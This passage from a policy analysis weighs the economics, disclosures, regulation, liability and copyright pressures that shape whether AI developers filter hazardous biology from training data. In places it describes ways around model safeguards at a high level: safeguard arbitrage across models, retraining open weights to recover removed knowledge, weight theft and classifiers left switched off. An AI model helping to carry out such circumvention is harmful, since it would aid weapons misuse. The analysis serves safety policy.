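Excluding the material at a cost of 21, as in the first section, would leave society about 29 better off and the developer about 20 worse off. The developer would choose exclusion only if it bore at least 42% of the harm. But 20 of the 21 was the value of useful data lost through exclusion. If filtering costs 1 and removes nothing useful, exclusion is just worth it to the developer too. If the chance of an attack were 4%, it would not be, because waiting would cost the developer only 0.88.

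The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the training data among the obstacles to filtering. The direct cost was small in the biology experiments, but the value of the lost data is much harder to estimate. The example also assumes that excluding the material prevents all of the harm, although an attacker might supply the missing papers or train the knowledge back in.

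In the worst cases, no developer could pay for more than a small share of the harm. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting deaths and illness as well as economic losses. If a company worth $500 billion paid out everything it had, it would cover about 3% of that.

Fear of ruin can still be a strong motive. If that company expected to lose everything after such a disaster, paying $21 million to avoid it would be worthwhile even if the risk were as small as one in 24,000. For society, the same payment would be worthwhile even if the risk were one in 760,000. A developer could therefore ignore some risks that society would pay to avoid, even if it expected a court to hold it fully responsible.

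### What developers say they filter

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a major release, and most cards include some information about the training data. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's card for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and Maiwald and colleagues describe two open-weight biology models.

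| Model | Weights | What the developer left out or how it filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | a "data processing pipeline" that reduces personal information, among other things |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | methods including "deduplication and classification" |
| Grok 4 Fast | closed | describes only a "general purpose data corpus" |
| gpt-oss | open | harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge |
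| Evo 2 | open | genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| ESM3-open | open | a large set of viral proteins |

Developers named the hazardous material they left out for the three open-weight models but not for the three closed ones. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, and a vague description doesn't mean that a developer filtered nothing. OpenAI, for example, originally built the gpt-oss filter for GPT-4o, which is closed. But OpenAI's descriptions of its filtering have become shorter. In the GPT-5 card, it mentioned "rigorous filtering" to reduce potential risks, while the Astra card has one sentence on filtering, which mentions only personal information.

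Test scores give some indirect evidence of how broadly a model's training data was filtered. Astra scored 55.8% on 322 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, on which 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%. A filter as broad as the one in *Deep Ignorance* would probably prevent such a high score, though a narrow filter aimed at the most dangerous papers could still allow it.

OpenAI discloses more about its copyright exclusions than its safety exclusions. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names the company's web crawler, explains how it treats robots.txt and cites a US government list of piracy sites that OpenAI uses when excluding data. On safety, OpenAI says little more than that it filtered the data. The official form asks about copyright opt-outs and illegal content.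 A virology paper is usually legal to publish and read, so its exclusion would belong under "other relevant information", where OpenAI wrote "N/A".

OpenAI also lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic training text, which would need filtering too if those models knew hazardous biology.

### Why closed developers can leave the knowledge in

A company that runs a model on its own computers can check every question and answer. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to find conversations about biology and a second model to judge whether an answer is too dangerous to show, and it can ban users. Anthropic's February risk report describes similar classifiers, vetting for users who want exemptions, protection against theft of the model's weights, and rewards of up to $45,000 for people who find ways around the safeguards. Anthropic does not list a pretraining filter among these safeguards,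 though it redacted one safeguard from the report.

These controls let a company give some customers more access than others. Anthropic offers the same weights under two names, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions, for vetted users. If Anthropic had excluded the biology from training, neither group could use it.

The controls fail when somebody forgets to switch them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such lapse, which Anthropic disclosed itself. The controls also fail if someone steals the weights. Anthropic thinks theft would be difficult for most attackers, but not necessarily for sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model would reduce the danger in both situations, so it has some value as a backup even for a closed model.

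An open-weight developer loses these controls on the day of release. It can no longer monitor use, trace misuse to its source or make users install a corrected version, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. The guide therefore recommends acting at lower levels of dangerous capability than for a closed model. It also recommends curating the training data. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to pose most of the risk, because the largest open models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain.

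Excluding hazardous material matters most for open-weight models, but their developers may have less financial reason to pay for it. Suppose untraceable misuse cuts the developer's share of the harm in the example from 2% to 1%. Unlearning after an attack would be pointless because nobody can recall the copies. Waiting would then cost the developer only 0.5, so it would not pay even 1 for filtering. Actual filtering is affordable, though. The earlier estimate of $357,000 for filtering and expert labels is about 1.3% of the $27 million that Z.AI spent on final training runs.

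### Customers who want the biology

Some of the most valuable customers for AI models work in biology. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a drug discovery tool but faced a backlash over safeguards that sent some biology and chemistry questions to an earlier model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic announced a change that reduced this rerouting for biology by about 85% in its tests. Many of the rerouted questions had been about everyday matters such as lab results and symptoms.

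OpenAI faces the same trade-off. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology test prompts, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 2.2% of harmless ones, up from 1.1%.

Vetted customers are worth a lot of money. One life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers. At an invented price of $200 a month, 10,000 users would bring in $24 million a year, more than the total cost of exclusion in the example. R&D World reports that Anthropic developed its exemption programme with the US government and offers it by invitation to selected US organisations. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access to Biology Research.

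Few of these customers need the most dangerous material. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how well models refuse dangerous biology requests, separates a small set of catastrophic topics from the much larger body of research with both good and bad uses. It recommends excluding only the catastrophic topics from training data. That would preserve most of the value for customers, but such a narrow filter has to be very accurate.

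### When rivals keep the knowledge

An attacker who can't get an answer from one model can try another. Suppose that two companies offer equally capable models and together account for the expected harm of 50 in the example. If one company excludes the hazardous material, most attackers switch to the other model, and expected harm falls only to 40. Society has paid 21 to prevent 10 of harm. If the second company also excludes the material, society pays another 21 and prevents the remaining 40. At that cost, exclusion is worthwhile only if both companies do it. If a filter can exclude the material for 1, exclusion is worthwhile even if only one company does it.

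Attackers can also combine answers from models that refuse different questions, a tactic *BioTIER* calls safeguard arbitrage. To address this, the paper proposes a minimum standard that every leading developer could adopt.

In its risk report, Anthropic assesses both marginal risk, which is what its models add to the risk from other developers, and absolute risk, which is what the risk would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The marginal standard can lead all developers to leave hazardous knowledge in their models, because each can truthfully say that removing it from its own model would change little. Anthropic judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be very low but not negligible by both standards.

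Open-weight models make the problem harder to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that these models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If a leading closed developer excluded hazardous knowledge but open-weight developers did not, this might delay attackers by only about a year.

Exclusion can also keep rivals from copying hazardous knowledge, because distillation can't pass on what the original model never learned. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists illicit distillation among the abuses the company disrupted, including one case that involved its most capable class of models.

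### What laws and audits reward

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) suggest that unlearning could help developers comply, but find legal uncertainty and large gaps in what current methods can do.

The final version of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lists data filtering as one possible safeguard, alongside refusal training and output filters. It also requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as further training, taking into account how the developer releases the model. A developer that keeps its model's weights closed can therefore rely on safe outputs, but one that releases them has a reason to exclude hazardous material from training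 or remove it durably afterwards. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risk, follow those plans and report serious incidents. An incident counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so in the example a 5% chance of paying it would add only 0.05 to the developer's cost of waiting.

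Under the California law, excluding material from training counts toward compliance only if the developer has promised to do it. A company that promises only an output filter can comply by running one, and promising to filter its training data as well adds an obligation it might breach. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach and also does not require durable removal. Its penalties are up to $3 million for repeat violations.

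In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that leading developers should also have to show how they had reduced risks such as biological weapons, and answer to a government agency with power to act on the results. Whether this would encourage developers to exclude hazardous knowledge from their models would depend on what evidence the agency accepted. If good results from an output filter were enough, a closed developer would have no reason to do more.

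An outside auditor who can only question the model will reward developers for safe outputs. To reward them for keeping hazardous material out of training, the auditor needs access to the filtering records and a sample of the training data. Rewarding durable removal after training requires access to the model's weights. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports but has not done so.

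### Liability, insurance and reputation

In the United States, victims of an attack could already sue a developer for negligence, but a court might decide that the attacker alone was responsible. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs. Plaintiffs in design-defect cases often have to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

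The low cost of filtering training data in the biology experiments would help plaintiffs show that a reasonable alternative design was available. A closed developer could reply that its output filter was also a reasonable design. An open-weight developer would find this harder to argue, because users can switch such a filter off. Product liability might therefore reward open-weight developers for excluding hazardous material or durably removing it, and closed developers mainly for keeping outputs safe. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the attacker used the model, which is difficult if the attacker ran a downloaded copy and deleted the records.

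Another 2025 bill, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish technical documentation. The bill does little about deliberate misuse.

Insurance can't add much to the incentive that liability creates, because an insurer pays only what the developer would owe. In the example, a policy covering the developer's liability of 20 would cost about 1 before the insurer's expenses and profit, so a discount for filtering could hardly exceed 1. An insurer might still encourage filtering by asking for filtering records before setting the price. If it charged every developer the same, a developer with full cover would save nothing by filtering. Many ordinary policies don't cover harm from biological weapons.

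Lawmakers could require developers to join a shared insurance pool, as US nuclear plant operators do. After a serious reactor accident, every operator may have to contribute once the responsible plant's insurance runs out. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care whether its rivals filtered their data, which none of the other measures does directly. But an open-weight developer abroad could stay out, and a pool could pay for only a small part of the damage from a pandemic.

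A developer's reputation depends mainly on how safe its model's outputs are. Customers notice immediately when a model refuses a harmless question, and journalists can test whether it answers a dangerous one, but neither group can see which papers the developer left out of the training data. If someone used a model to help carry out an attack, its developer could lose a great deal of business, but only if investigators identified the model.

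### How copyright disputes affect safety

Copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to record where their training files came from, and those records can also help with safety filtering. A developer that knows the source of each paper can exclude a virology archive without searching it. If it later finds a gap in its filter, it can check which models trained on the missed papers. The records save little money, because filtering is cheap even without them. They are more useful to an auditor who wants to confirm that the excluded papers stayed out of training.

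The same lawsuits discourage developers from showing those records to anyone. Fortune lists copyright concerns and competition among the reasons companies reveal so little about pretraining. A list of training files would help plaintiffs' lawyers as well as safety researchers. Confidential audits could solve much of this problem if courts did not let plaintiffs obtain the auditors' files.

Copyright settlements have also given developers little reason to improve unlearning, because rights holders have accepted output filters, money or new models instead. In the Munich ruling against Suno, however, the court objected to songs in the weights themselves. If other courts follow it, developers will have a commercial reason to improve how they remove memorised songs.

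Methods for removing copyrighted material might not need to withstand further training. Hardly anyone would retrain a model to recover the song "Daddy Cool" when they can stream it, but an attacker might well retrain one to recover hazardous biology. So copyright owners have little reason to pay for tamper resistance, which matters most for the safety of open-weight models.
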